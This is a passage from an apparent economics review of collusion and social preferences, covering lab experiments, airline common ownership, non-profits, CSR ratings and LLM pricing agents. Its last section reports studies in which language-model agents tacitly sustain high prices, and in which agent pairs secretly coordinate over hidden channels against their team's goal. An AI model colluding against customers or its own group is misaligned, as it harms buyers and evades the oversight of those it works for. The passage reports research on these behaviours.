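The explanation does not fully fit the Norwegian results. If past experience shapes what people expect, students who had watched most of their partners collude should no longer have found it surprising, and the bond should have weakened in the later matches. But the gap between the two versions was widest in those matches. Students also colluded more in the opening round of those matches, before they had any history with their new partner. They may have anticipated a bond, or they may have learned that collusion was normal. Researchers could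 test this by letting each pair divide some money between themselves after a match. If shared harm creates bonds, partners who colluded at the organization's expense should be more generous to each other than partners who colluded harmlessly.

Research on corruption gives mixed evidence on whether people hold back. In bribery experiments that Klaus Abbink and colleagues ran in the early 2000s, bribers and officials built relationships despite the harm to others, but Johnsen and Kvaløy note that the harm did not increase corruption. In a 2009 experiment by Abigail Barr and Danila Serra, people offered fewer bribes when the harm to the public was large and the instructions described the situation as corruption.

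Johnsen and Kvaløy also mention sociological theories in which a group becomes more united when outsiders would gain from its breakup. A strong version of this idea holds that people want to harm outsiders and that this desire goes together with loyalty to their own group. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues see little evidence for either claim. Malmendier and Schmidt's account doesn't require hostility, since the outsider's loss matters only because it makes the partner's cooperation unexpected.

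Knowing basic facts about a partner doesn't seem to create a bond. In a second round of Haucap and colleagues' experiment, sellers got a new partner and learned that person's gender, age and length of study. Collusion in the harm treatment fell from 38% to 30%, which could be due to chance. But men colluded significantly less than before, especially with other men, and those who strongly disliked being let down by another person held back most. The men expected other men to cooperate about as often as women, so pessimism about other men wasn't the reason. Haucap and colleagues suggest that old boys' networks may help collusion only when members are close enough for trust to overcome the fear of betrayal.

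The two main studies disagree about whether men or women collude more when it harms outsiders. In Haucap and colleagues' experiment, harm to the consumer reduced collusion from 52% to 32% among women and from 51% to 45% among men. A later version, *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), again finds that the harm mainly reduces collusion among women, specifically those who are guilt-averse. Johnsen found the reverse in her doctoral research, according to *Kvinner er verst til a konspirere* (2015), an article in the Norwegian psychology journal Psykologtidsskriftet. Men cooperated more in the ordinary game, but women were the main drivers of collusion at the public's expense. Johnsen suggested that women may prefer a few close relationships and men many weak ones.

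Haucap and colleagues' conclusion that having more women in management could reduce collusion seems premature. Their direct test of whether harm to outsiders affects women's behavior more than men's is significant only at the 10% level, and the results of the Norwegian experiment point in the opposite direction.

### Why the results conflict

Concern for outsiders can restrain people even in repeated games, as Cotten, Li and Santore (2020) found in *Social Preferences and Collusion*. Two sellers chose quantities in a repeated market. In one treatment the consumer was a person, who earned nothing when the sellers successfully colluded on low quantities and something otherwise. In the other treatment the consumer was a robot. Sellers facing a person chose collusive quantities less often and earned lower profits. This is a counterexample to the simple reconciliation that people spare outsiders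 in one-off games and forget about them in long relationships.

Those lower profits make this better evidence of concern for consumers than the one-shot experiments. Sellers gave up money they could have made by colluding, even though the game was repeated and gave them the same opportunity to form bonds as the Norwegian one. Repetition may be necessary for such bonds, but it clearly doesn't guarantee that they will outweigh concern for consumers.

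The type of victim fits the pattern better. In Cotten and colleagues' market, collusion left a particular person with nothing, and in Haucap and colleagues' experiment it took half of a particular person's €6. In the Norwegian study, the victim was an organization that would carry on with or without the money. Collusion also only meant that the organization missed out on a payment, rather than losing money it already had, and many people feel less guilty about failing to give than about taking. One exception is the 2011 experiment by Engel and Zhurakhovska, where the outsider was another participant and harm still made no difference.

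The size of the harm probably matters as well. James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis tested this in 2015 with one-shot coordination games, in which players do best by choosing matching actions. According to Johnsen and Kvaløy, players accepted a cost to avoid imposing a large loss on a third party, but ignored the third party when their own incentives to do so were strong enough. In the model, players with a small positive θ would behave this way, because θ would change their choices only in close cases.

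In Norway, each defection gave the organization only about €0.33, but a student who defected in every round would have raised more than €40 for it over the session. That is substantial next to the €55 that the average student took home. The students made more than a hundred separate decisions and may never have thought about the total.

Expectations can magnify all of these differences. A visible victim makes a player less willing to collude and more doubtful that a partner will. If both players have this doubt, neither wants to risk colluding alone and earning 12 while the other earns 50. A victim that is an organization few people think about creates less doubt, and once most students have started to collude, others have reason to follow. The Norwegian students' initial restraint and later collusion fit this explanation reasonably well. One test would be to run the same repeated game with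 a person in the room in place of the organization. If victims matter as much as the comparison suggests, collusion should stay below the baseline even in the thirtieth match.

### From students to firms

These experiments can show whether changing who suffers, with everything else the same, changes what people do. They provide very little evidence of how often firms collude. For example, 38% of sellers chose a high price in an online game, but this is not an estimate of how many managers would join a cartel.

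Haucap and colleagues defend their focus on individuals by noting that cartels are usually formed by people such as product managers, sometimes without the board's knowledge. A manager's guilt could therefore matter. But managers face different trade-offs from the student volunteers in the laboratory. A student who gives up a few euros for a consumer loses only their own money, whereas a manager gives up shareholders' money and may see that as a breach of duty rather than an act of kindness. Unlike the students, the manager also risks a bonus or a job by undercutting the cartel, and a fine or a prison sentence by joining it.

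Firms may also select people who hold back less. In Haucap and colleagues' harm treatment, sellers who scored higher on a combined measure of patience and individualism colluded more. Patience shouldn't have mattered in a game that people played only once, so individualism probably explains most of that result. If competitive companies tend to promote individualistic people, experiments with students will overstate how much managers hold back.

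A firm's customers are often more like the student organization than like the person who went home with nothing. Each loses a little, the seller never meets most of them, and many may not know they have lost anything. Cartel partners may know each other for years, whereas Johnsen and Kvaløy's students formed whatever bonds they had with anonymous strangers, in about four rounds and without talking. For both reasons, laboratory results probably understate how far a real cartel member's loyalty could outweigh concern for the public.

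Finally, managers have more experience than the participants in these experiments. Participants in the Norwegian experiment held back only early on, and the sellers in Haucap and colleagues' study made only two pricing decisions each. Managers repeatedly face the same few rivals when they set prices, so results from people new to a game are a poor guide to managers' behavior.

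## Evidence from firms with shared owners, non-profit status or social goals

Researchers can't use a dictator game to measure a firm's social preferences, as they can with a person. They usually try to work out whose payoffs a firm takes into account by starting from its observable features, such as its ownership, legal form or score from a rating agency.

### Investors who own competing firms

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing firms. An investor with equal stakes in two competing airlines doesn't gain when one cuts fares to take passengers from the other. One holding rises in value while the other falls, and the lower fares reduce the airlines' combined profit. If managers act in this investor's interest, they will put some weight on their rival's profit, whatever they feel about the rival.

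Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, calculate the weight from shareholdings. Firm 1's rival weight on firm 2 is

λ = Σ(control over firm 1 × stake in firm 2) / Σ(control over firm 1 × stake in firm 1),

where each sum covers all of firm 1's shareholders. Suppose firm 1 has two large shareholders who each own 10% of it and share control equally. One of them also owns 10% of firm 2, and the other owns none of it. Firm 1's λ is then 0.5. If firm 2's ownership mirrors this, the one-shot margin in the running example rises from 4 to 5.14.

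The weight a firm puts on a rival's profit can exceed 1 if the people who control the firm own more of the rival than of the firm itself. Azar and Vives calculate that at the end of 2014 American Airlines valued a dollar of United's profit at $1.15 of its own, while United valued a dollar of American's profit at only 53 cents. The investment firm Capital Group was the largest voter at both airlines, with 5.35% of the votes at American and 11.28% at United, which probably explains much of the difference.

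These numbers depend on an assumption about control. Azar and Vives measure a shareholder's control by how often it would cast the deciding vote in an election. Lufthansa held 15.7% of the votes at JetBlue, which gives it 26.6% of the control under this method. A simpler method sets control equal to the share of votes, and their main results hold under both. Neither method shows whether managers do what their shareholders want.

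### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known evidence comes from Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They tracked fares on individual US routes over time and found that fares rose when the airlines on a route came to share more owners. They estimate that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. For comparison, the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%. Passenger numbers tended to fall as common ownership rose, so investors are unlikely to have simply been buying airline shares ahead of a rise in demand.

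Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airlines made up a small part of both portfolios, so expectations about fares probably had nothing to do with the deal. Combining the portfolios raised common ownership more on some routes than on others. Azar and colleagues use this variation to estimate that common ownership as a whole may raise fares by 10% to 12%. The purchase itself raised fares by only about half a percent.

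The main challenge concerns the measure of common ownership, which combines the airlines' ownership with their market shares on each route. Market shares can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. For example, when an airline leaves a route, the remaining airlines gain market share and can charge more.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the effects of ownership and market shares. They found no significant link to fares when they combined real ownership with placebo market shares, but a strong one when they combined real market shares with placebo ownership. They concluded that market shares produced the link originally found between common ownership and fares.

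Dennis and colleagues also found that the result depends on other assumptions. It loses statistical significance if shareholders influence managers by means that don't depend on voting rights, such as threatening to sell their shares. It becomes much weaker if shareholders lose control of an airline, or their claim on its profits, when it goes bankrupt. At least one major airline was operating under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied.

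Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, replied that the placebo market shares did not stay fixed. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero but left the other airlines' shares unchanged, so the shares no longer added up to 100%.

The error can be large. If three equal airlines each have a λ of 0.5 on the others, the placebo measure starts at 0.33 and falls to 0.11 when one leaves, although nobody has bought or sold a share. Fares usually rise when an airline leaves, so the error would tend to hide a positive link between common ownership and fares. When Azar and colleagues used only changes in λ between airlines that stayed on the route, the link was positive and significant.

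This convincingly answers half of the challenge. The other half remains, because placebo ownership combined with real market shares still predicted fares. Azar and colleagues accept that market shares biased their original estimates, but find that removing the bias makes the estimates larger. A better placebo also can't resolve how to treat control or bankrupt airlines.

The two sides also disagree about what the original paper claimed. Azar and colleagues say they explicitly declined to interpret the correlation between ownership and fares as causal. But the 2017 version calls the 3% to 7% difference an "effect of common ownership", which readers could easily have taken as a causal claim. The evidence from BlackRock's purchase supports a causal interpretation better, though it relies on much less variation in ownership.

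Even if shared owners do raise fares, managers may not care about their rivals' profits. Azar and colleagues point out that investors need not ask for higher prices. If the largest shareholders never push for tougher competition, managers may avoid the effort of competing hard, and fares would then rise as if λ were positive.

### Owners of the whole economy

Many of the largest investors hold index funds, which own shares in almost every large listed company. These include companies that buy airline tickets or sell other things to air travelers. High fares therefore hurt some of the investors who profit from them.

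Azar and Vives (2021) model shared ownership across a whole economy in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*. When one industry produces more, its products become cheaper relative to those of other industries. This hurts an investor who owns only that industry, but an investor who also owns the other industries gains from the rise in their relative prices.

In the version that Azar and Vives use for airlines, a firm's margin as a share of its price is approximately

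[s + (1 − s)λ_within − λ_across]/e

when its industry is a small part of the economy. Here s is the firm's market share, λ_within is its average weight on rivals and λ_across is its average weight on firms in other industries. The number e measures how easily buyers switch from one industry's products to another's. The table shows the margin for an industry with two equal firms and an e of 3, the value that Azar and Vives use in their simulations.

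| Weight on rivals | Weight on firms in other industries | Margin as a share of price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Widening the reference group from one industry to the whole economy reverses the effect on price. In the last row, every firm acts as part of one company that produces everything. Its owners spend their profits on its products, so by setting high prices they would only be overcharging themselves. The weight on other industries works much like the consumer weight θ.

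Workers own no shares in the 2021 model, so they are still outside the group. When a firm hires more people, wages rise for every employer, so an investor who owns every employer has a reason to discourage hiring. With full diversification, the markup on products disappears, but the incentive to hold wages down is as strong as it would be for a single employer. This incentive would also disappear if the owners and the workers were the same people.

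The net effect on output and wages depends on how much the supply of labor increases when wages rise. Azar and Vives consider a case in which a 1% rise in wages increases the supply of labor by 0.6% and e is again 3. Common ownership then reduces output if there are many industries and investors diversify only through economy-wide funds. With two firms per industry, a 1% rise in wages would have to increase the supply of labor by more than 5% for common ownership to raise output. The airline version assumes that employers can hire any number of people at the going wage, so this problem does not arise.

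Azar and Vives tested the theory's predictions about prices on airline data from 2001 to 2019. As predicted, fares rose with the weight an airline gave to other airlines and fell with the weight it gave to large companies outside the industry. At the average values of the two weights, their estimates imply that common ownership raises fares by about 2%.

In late 2014, Delta's average weight was 0.73 on other airlines and 0.76 on large companies outside the industry. In the estimates with the most controls, the weight on other airlines alone would raise fares by about 12%, but adding the weight on outside companies would reduce the increase to less than 1%.

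The two effects are hard to separate because the weights have a correlation of 0.90, so airlines with a high value of one nearly always have a high value of the other. Estimates for two variables this closely correlated can easily be large and opposite in sign by chance. Azar and Vives got the same signs when they used only changes in ownership caused by mergers between financial institutions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They also found that common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest index fund managers, was associated with lower fares overall, while common ownership by other investors was associated with higher fares.

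When two airlines share an owner, the effect on fares depends partly on what else the owner holds, so shared ownership alone isn't enough to predict even whether fares will rise or fall.

### Investors accused of cutting coal output

Owners may also want less output for reasons unrelated to profit. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had used their shares in competing coal producers to reduce coal output (*Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, Climate Litigation Database). The states cited the investors' votes against coal company directors and their membership in climate groups whose members promised to use their shareholdings to cut emissions.

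As in the earlier pollution example, two different objectives could lead to the same cut in output. An investor who owns several coal producers might want higher coal prices, or might care about the people emissions harm. The states' case is about the second motive. In August 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and listed the investors' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" among the facts that suggested an agreement. According to ESG Today, the judge also acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and that the circumstantial evidence made it "a close call".

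Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million while denying that it had broken the law. For five years, when it votes its American funds' shares or talks to the companies they invest in, it must act solely to further the financial interests of the funds' investors. It also promised not to urge any company to reduce its carbon emissions. The case against the other two was still going on in April 2026.

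The settlement rules out the environmental motive but not the financial one. A fund that owns competing coal producers may well earn more if they all produce less, which is the usual worry about common ownership. The settlement does restrict some ways of acting on the financial motive. For example, Vanguard can't threaten to sell its shares to pressure a company, and it can't join organizations that advocate specific output targets.

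### Non-profit sellers

A non-profit organization has no owners to pay its surplus to, but it can spend the surplus on things it cares about, so it may still have a reason to overcharge. Philipson and Posner argued in 2009 that even altruistic organizations may gain from restricting competition, and the running example shows how this can happen.

Suppose each of two non-profits values its own profit plus a quarter of consumer surplus. If they agree to produce 8 in total instead of competing, each one's profit rises from 11.5 to 16. The value each places on the outcome rises from 23 to 24, so both prefer the agreement. Their customers lose about 14 in surplus, more than the roughly 9 that the non-profits gain in combined profit.

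An organization may also care more about some people than others. For example, two hospitals might spend all their profit on free care for poor patients. Compared with ordinary competition, charging the monopoly price would raise $4 more for free care and cost paying patients $14. The hospitals would prefer the monopoly price if they valued $1 of free care more than $3.50 in savings for paying patients. If each also thought the other spent its money equally well, its λ would be 1, and both would keep prices high without any agreement.

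*United States v. Brown University* was an antitrust case about universities that agreed on financial aid. A grant is a discount on tuition, so if universities agree not to outbid each other for the same students, some of those students will pay more. The universities may spend the savings on aid for poorer applicants or on buildings and salaries.

Non-profit status isn't enough to predict which of these will happen. It shows that no shareholder will receive the surplus, but not how the organization weighs its customers against the other people it could help. An authority would have to find out where the money from higher prices goes and whether the people who pay more are better or worse off than those who benefit.

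### Social ratings and cartels

Ratings seem to come closer to measuring a company's concern for others. Ferrés and Marcet (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct*, compared the ratings of 80 listed American companies that had taken part in 56 cartels with those of similar companies in the same industries. The ratings came from the financial data company MSCI and covered 1998 to 2016. Companies gained credit for "strengths", such as good treatment of employees, and lost it for "concerns".

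| Average standardized score | Cartel companies | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Concerns | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| Strengths minus concerns | 0.023 | 0.009 |

The cartel companies had more concerns but also more strengths, and they scored higher overall. This doesn't mean that responsible companies are more likely to form cartels. The cartel companies were much larger, with an average market share of 22% compared with 3% for the others, and large companies have more opportunities to do things, good or bad, that a rating agency will notice. The study also covers only detected cartels, which by one estimate make up 10% to 30% of the total.

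The changes over time are more informative because they compare each company with itself. Ferrés and Marcet found no significant change in the ratings while companies were colluding. After the cartels broke up, the companies' strengths rose by about three-quarters of the sample average, while their concerns stayed about the same. The increase began around the time the public learned of an official investigation and continued after the fines.

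The timing fits an effort to repair a reputation much better than a real change in values. Companies that had more cash or faced stronger competition improved their ratings more. Companies that improved early in an investigation received smaller fines than those that improved later. But Ferrés and Marcet split the companies by the fines they eventually received, a weakness they acknowledge, so this doesn't show that good works reduce fines. Companies in less serious trouble may simply have responded sooner.

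A high rating is weak evidence of how much weight a company gives to consumers' welfare. Ferrés and Marcet scored companies on diversity and on their treatment of communities, employees and the environment. They left out the category for products because cartel members can collude on quality as well as on price. A company could sincerely care about everyone these scores cover and still overcharge its customers, who aren't among them.

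### Agreements to act responsibly

Companies sometimes say they need to cooperate to behave responsibly. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, on the grounds that customers would save electricity and water and the environment would benefit. But Gomez Martinez and his co-authors also describe a cartel of truck makers that agreed to delay engine technology that would have lowered emissions, and a cartel of German carmakers that agreed to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. All three agreements concerned environmental technology, so their subject did not show whether the companies wanted to protect the public.

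The experiment by Gomez Martinez and his co-authors avoids this problem because they measured participants' concern for others directly, in a separate test before the market opened. Sellers who had shown more concern for the third party offered the fair good more often. Buyers who had shown more concern were more likely to avoid the harm, by choosing the fair good or buying nothing.

Across all pairs, sellers were more likely to offer the same type of good when they could negotiate, and sometimes both chose the unfair one. This contradicted the theoretical prediction by Gomez Martinez and his co-authors that permission to cooperate would make sellers' products more varied, although permission did have that effect among the least concerned pairs.

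They then ran two more experiments. In one, the unfair good caused carbon emissions instead of harming another participant. In the other, sellers could agree only that both would offer the fair good, which is closer to what a regulator would want to permit. With some exceptions, the results were similar to those of the first experiment.

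## Language-model agents given different preferences

Unlike a manager, a language model can be given something close to a new set of preferences. A developer can state an objective in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the desired behavior.

### High prices from an instruction to make money

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first circulated in 2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail and repeats it with a different model.

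In the original study, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds in the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula and couldn't message the other agent.

Fish and her co-authors compared two prompts, both of which told the agent that its top priority was to maximize the user's profit in the long run. The profit prompt also warned against doing anything that would undermine profitability. The competitive prompt encouraged the agent to explore, even with risky or aggressive prices, and added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Neither prompt mentioned colluding, retaliating or coordinating.

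Over 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the one-shot equilibrium. They were much higher with the profit prompt, and some exceeded the monopoly price.

The agents' notes suggest a reason, since agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and her co-authors rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and restarted the market from that point. Prices rose significantly. The agents also tended to raise their prices after their rival raised its price and lower them after it cut its price, as sellers who reward and punish each other would.

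A self-interested seller may keep prices high to avoid a price war, but a seller with a positive rival weight, λ, needs no such threat. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two motives. Its agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and the prompt stated how far ahead each agent should care about profit. Two patient agents settled about 22% above the competitive price. A patient agent and a short-sighted one settled about 10% above it, and two short-sighted agents charged almost exactly the competitive price.

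Five patient agents also ended up charging only 3% above the competitive price. In the running example, five sellers with λ = 0.5 would still earn a margin of 4.5, compared with 2 for five self-interested sellers. DeepSeek-R1's prices therefore look like those of a patient seller with λ close to zero. This evidence isn't conclusive, because telling an agent to ignore the future may make it compete harder for other reasons.

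### What GPT-4o's choices imply about its preferences

An instruction to make money doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as if λ were zero. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play games in which two players can help or exploit each other. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Defecting always earns the second player more, yet when the first player cooperated, GPT-4o did too 98% of the time, compared with 31% for human participants in an earlier study. It still did so almost every time when Lu and colleagues told it to act as a purely self-interested participant and earn as many points as possible for itself.

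Lu and colleagues summarize such choices with a formula that combines Kantian morality and inequity aversion:

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

All of these are expected values, given what the player believes the other will do. The symbols α and β have the same meaning as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and κ is the weight on the Kantian question. (The paper also uses λ, but for how random the choices are, not for a rival weight.)

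GPT-4o's estimated β is 0.61, against 0.24 for the human participants. If κ is ignored, a player with a β of 0.61 who is ahead would give up a dollar whenever the other player gained more than about 64 cents. GPT-4o's estimated α is only 0.04, which implies almost no aversion to being behind. In a pricing game, a β of 0.5 or more would be enough for two sellers to keep prices at the monopoly level even if they met only once.

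These numbers describe GPT-4o's choices in a few games and may be a poor guide to how it would set prices. Lu and colleagues warn against reading them as the model's real preferences. GPT-4o hardly reacted when the payoffs changed, so it may just have had a habit of cooperating, which the formula can only represent as a strong dislike of being ahead. OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemmas, so the habit isn't common to all language models.

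### Training agents to be self-interested or Kantian

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and worked answers. The self-interested version's answers maximized the player's own expected payoff. The Kantian version's answers gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if both players followed the same strategy (κ = 0.5). In 80% of the examples, the intended preference led to a different choice from alternatives such as altruism and inequity aversion, which made it harder for the model to learn the wrong preference.

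The training worked fairly well on games like those in the examples. The self-interested version never returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas, while the Kantian version did so 89% of the time.

The Kantian version also seems to have learned more than a habit of cooperating. In one test game, two cooperators earn 45 each, but a defector and a cooperator earn 90 and 10, an average of 50. A player who is equally likely to have either role should therefore prefer a rule under which the first player defects and the second cooperates. When the prompt did not describe the agent's identity, the Kantian version chose this rule every time.

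Lu and colleagues next put the agents into the pricing market with prompts adapted from Fish and her co-authors. Each unit costs $1 to make, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The table gives average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

| Agents in the market | Profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untuned | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two self-interested | 1.726 | 1.475 |
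| Two Kantian | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Mixed pair, self-interested agent | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Mixed pair, Kantian agent | 1.683 | 1.490 |

With the profit prompt, the untuned agents' prices averaged about 81% of the way from the one-shot price to the monopoly price, compared with 56% for the self-interested agents and 37% for the Kantian agents. If every round had matched these averages, consumer surplus would have been about 39 with the untuned agents, 49 with the self-interested ones and 56 with the Kantian ones.

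The prompt affected the price at least as much as the training did. Switching from the profit prompt to the competitive one lowered the price by 0.31 for untuned agents and 0.20 for Kantian ones. Replacing untuned agents with Kantian ones lowered it by 0.20 with the profit prompt and 0.09 with the competitive one.

### Why the Kantian agents charged least

Theory predicts the opposite order for the two trained versions. As in the quantity market, a Kantian seller that considers only sellers should charge as much as one that puts an equal weight on its rival's profit. If each seller serves a share s of all potential buyers, the equilibrium margin in this market is

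1/(4[1 − (1 + κ)s]).

Self-interested sellers (κ = 0) charge 1.47. Sellers with a κ of 0.5 charge about 1.71, even if they meet only once and make no threats.

Imperfect training doesn't explain the reversal. Lu and colleagues estimated the same formula for the trained versions, and their estimates can be used to calculate which prices two such sellers could sustain in a single round. A seller considering undercutting its rival would end up ahead, so it acts as if λ were (κ + β)/(1 − β). A seller considering raising its price would end up behind, so it acts as if λ were (κ − α)/(1 + α). As with ordinary inequity aversion, this gives a range of equilibrium prices.

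| Player | κ | α | β | One-shot equilibrium prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.45 to 1.68 |
| Untuned GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 1.48 to at least 1.93 |
| Self-interested version | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 1.56 to 1.71 |
| Kantian version | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 1.67 to at least 1.93 |

The untuned agents' prices fall within their range. The Kantian agents priced below their own range with both prompts, although collusion should only have raised their prices.

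Lu and colleagues suggest that pricing below the one-shot equilibrium is consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. This explanation doesn't work if "everyone" means the two sellers. If both charge 1.436, they earn about 41 together, compared with 45 at the one-shot equilibrium and 67.5 at the monopoly price. A seller that considered what would happen if its rival charged the same price would therefore want a higher one.

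The suggestion makes more sense if the agents also took buyers into account. Nothing in the 400 training games encouraged this, since each had two players and no outsiders. The only information about customers in the pricing prompts was how much they would pay. A model already trained on a great deal of human writing could still have taken buyers into account without being told to.

But the prices don't fit a stable concern of this kind. A seller with a κ of 0.5 would charge 1.436 only if it also had a consumer weight, θ, of about 0.5. Two such sellers would together give the buyers' surplus full weight, so they would most like to agree on a price equal to the cost of production. They would have no reason to hold the price at 1.639, as the Kantian agents did with the profit prompt.

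A price slightly below the one-shot equilibrium isn't good evidence of concern for buyers. When Garra repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the average price under the competitive prompt was also below the one-shot equilibrium, and only 29% of the 21 runs ended above it, although nobody had trained those agents to be moral. An agent that has just read that lower prices sell more may cut its price too far.

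A side effect of the training is a better explanation. The Kantian agents tended to settle on a price and stay there, varying it less within a run than the other agents did. An agent that stops experimenting early may never discover that both sellers could earn more at a higher price. Lu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they show that the training changed behavior far outside the games. On a sample of 100 prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the safety score rose from 0.22 for untuned GPT-4o to 0.84 after fine-tuning. The training used a few hundred prisoner's dilemmas, none of them about harmful requests, so it could also have changed pricing in ways unrelated to κ.

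The difference may also be chance. Each condition had only three runs, and Lu and colleagues give no standard errors for the prices. They count 60 observations per condition, but prices in neighboring rounds of the same run are far from independent. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact two-sided test could not have given a p-value below 0.10, even if all three Kantian runs had ended with lower prices than all three self-interested runs. The Kantian agents charged the least with both prompts, but if the rankings were random, the same one of the three types would charge the least both times in a third of cases.

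More runs would not fully solve the problem, because there was only one trained model of each type. A hundred runs could show that this particular Kantian model prices low, but showing that Kantian training lowers prices would require training several models on different sets of examples.

When a Kantian agent faced a self-interested one, the Kantian agent charged slightly more with both prompts. In theory, the Kantian seller should charge more, at about 1.69 in a one-shot game against 1.57 for its rival. Lu and colleagues note that the Kantian agent's reluctance to change its price let the self-interested agent keep its own price high and earn more. This is another reason why the low prices in the all-Kantian market are weak evidence that a moral seller protects customers.

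### Objectives that name the customer

A developer can directly instruct an agent to care about buyers. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this approach in simulated markets for expert services, such as medicine or law, where customers often can't tell whether they received the service they needed.

In each market, four experts competed for four customers, and all eight were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A customer had either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and gained 10 if the expert solved it. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. Experts set a price for each treatment in advance, and unless the rules prevented it, they could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers could stay out of the market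 and receive 1.6.

Erlei and Meub gave the experts one of three objectives or none. Self-interested experts had to maximize their own payoff. The prompt for inequity-averse experts read "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", where Player B was the customer. "Efficiency-loving" experts had to maximize the sum of their own payoff and the customer's. No objective mentioned the other experts, so λ was zero, at least in the instructions.

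When told to be self-interested or given no objective, the experts nearly always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. They almost never planned this under the other two objectives, even though the rules did not prevent fraud. A single sentence therefore changed GPT-5.1's behavior, whereas GPT-4o had still returned cooperation when instructed to be self-interested.

Customers gained most when the experts maximized the pair's total payoff. Over 16 rounds in the market without rules against fraud, the customers together earned about $405 on average, while the experts lost about $60. With self-interested experts, the customers earned $160 if they couldn't recognize individual experts from round to round. If they could, they earned $55, about half of the $102 they would have received by staying out of the market.

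The experts' losses resemble those of sellers with θ = 1 and no concern for each other in the quantity market. In that market, pricing below cost led to wasteful overproduction, but here each customer needed only one treatment, so the price mostly moved money between customer and expert. An expert who maximizes the pair's total payoff has no reason to care about the price, except that a high one may drive the customer away. The instruction to maximize the total therefore did little to keep the experts from working at a loss.

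Inequity-averse experts used prices to share the gains more evenly. In single-round markets where customers could verify which treatment they had received, these experts charged an average of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, an honest expert and the customer each gain 4 when the problem is small and 2 when it is big. But customers stayed away, perhaps because the experts profited more from the cheap treatment.

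In the repeated markets, customers did come, but inequity-averse experts often used the expensive treatment for small problems, which wasted 4 each time. Erlei and Meub think the experts were trying to reduce differences in payoffs.

These results connect preferences to customers' welfare much more clearly than Lu and colleagues' test of Kantian agents does, because the fairness instruction named the customer. They don't show that concern for rivals would have hurt customers, since no group of experts had that objective. A direct test would keep the market the same and replace "Player B" (the customer) in the fairness instruction with the other experts. If the reference group matters as much as theory predicts, the fairness instruction should then help customers much less and might raise prices.

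### Favoring a partner over everyone else

Agents may also start to serve a smaller group than their developer intended. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents with a shared goal, such as allocating software tasks or hospital transfers. The agents had a team reward, and everyone affected by the score belonged to the team. The researchers then gave two of the agents a channel that the others couldn't see.

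With most of the nineteen models, the pair showed some tendency to favor each other at the expense of the shared goal without being told to. Nakamura and colleagues call this unprompted collusion. Their definition is broader than the economic one because it covers any coordinated departure from the group's objective and doesn't require a threat of punishment.

The researchers' evidence comes from the agents' actions and from a language model's ratings of their messages. These measures can give different results, since some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that didn't benefit the pair. A private message can also look worse than it is. In one unprompted exchange that the researchers cite, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which could easily help the whole team.

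Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, instead asked whether agents would accept an unfair advantage. Four agents played either a bluffing game or a game about harvesting apples and cleaning a shared river. One agent could accept a secret messaging channel or secret strategic advice and choose a partner to share it with. The researchers told that agent the arrangement was unfair to the other players.

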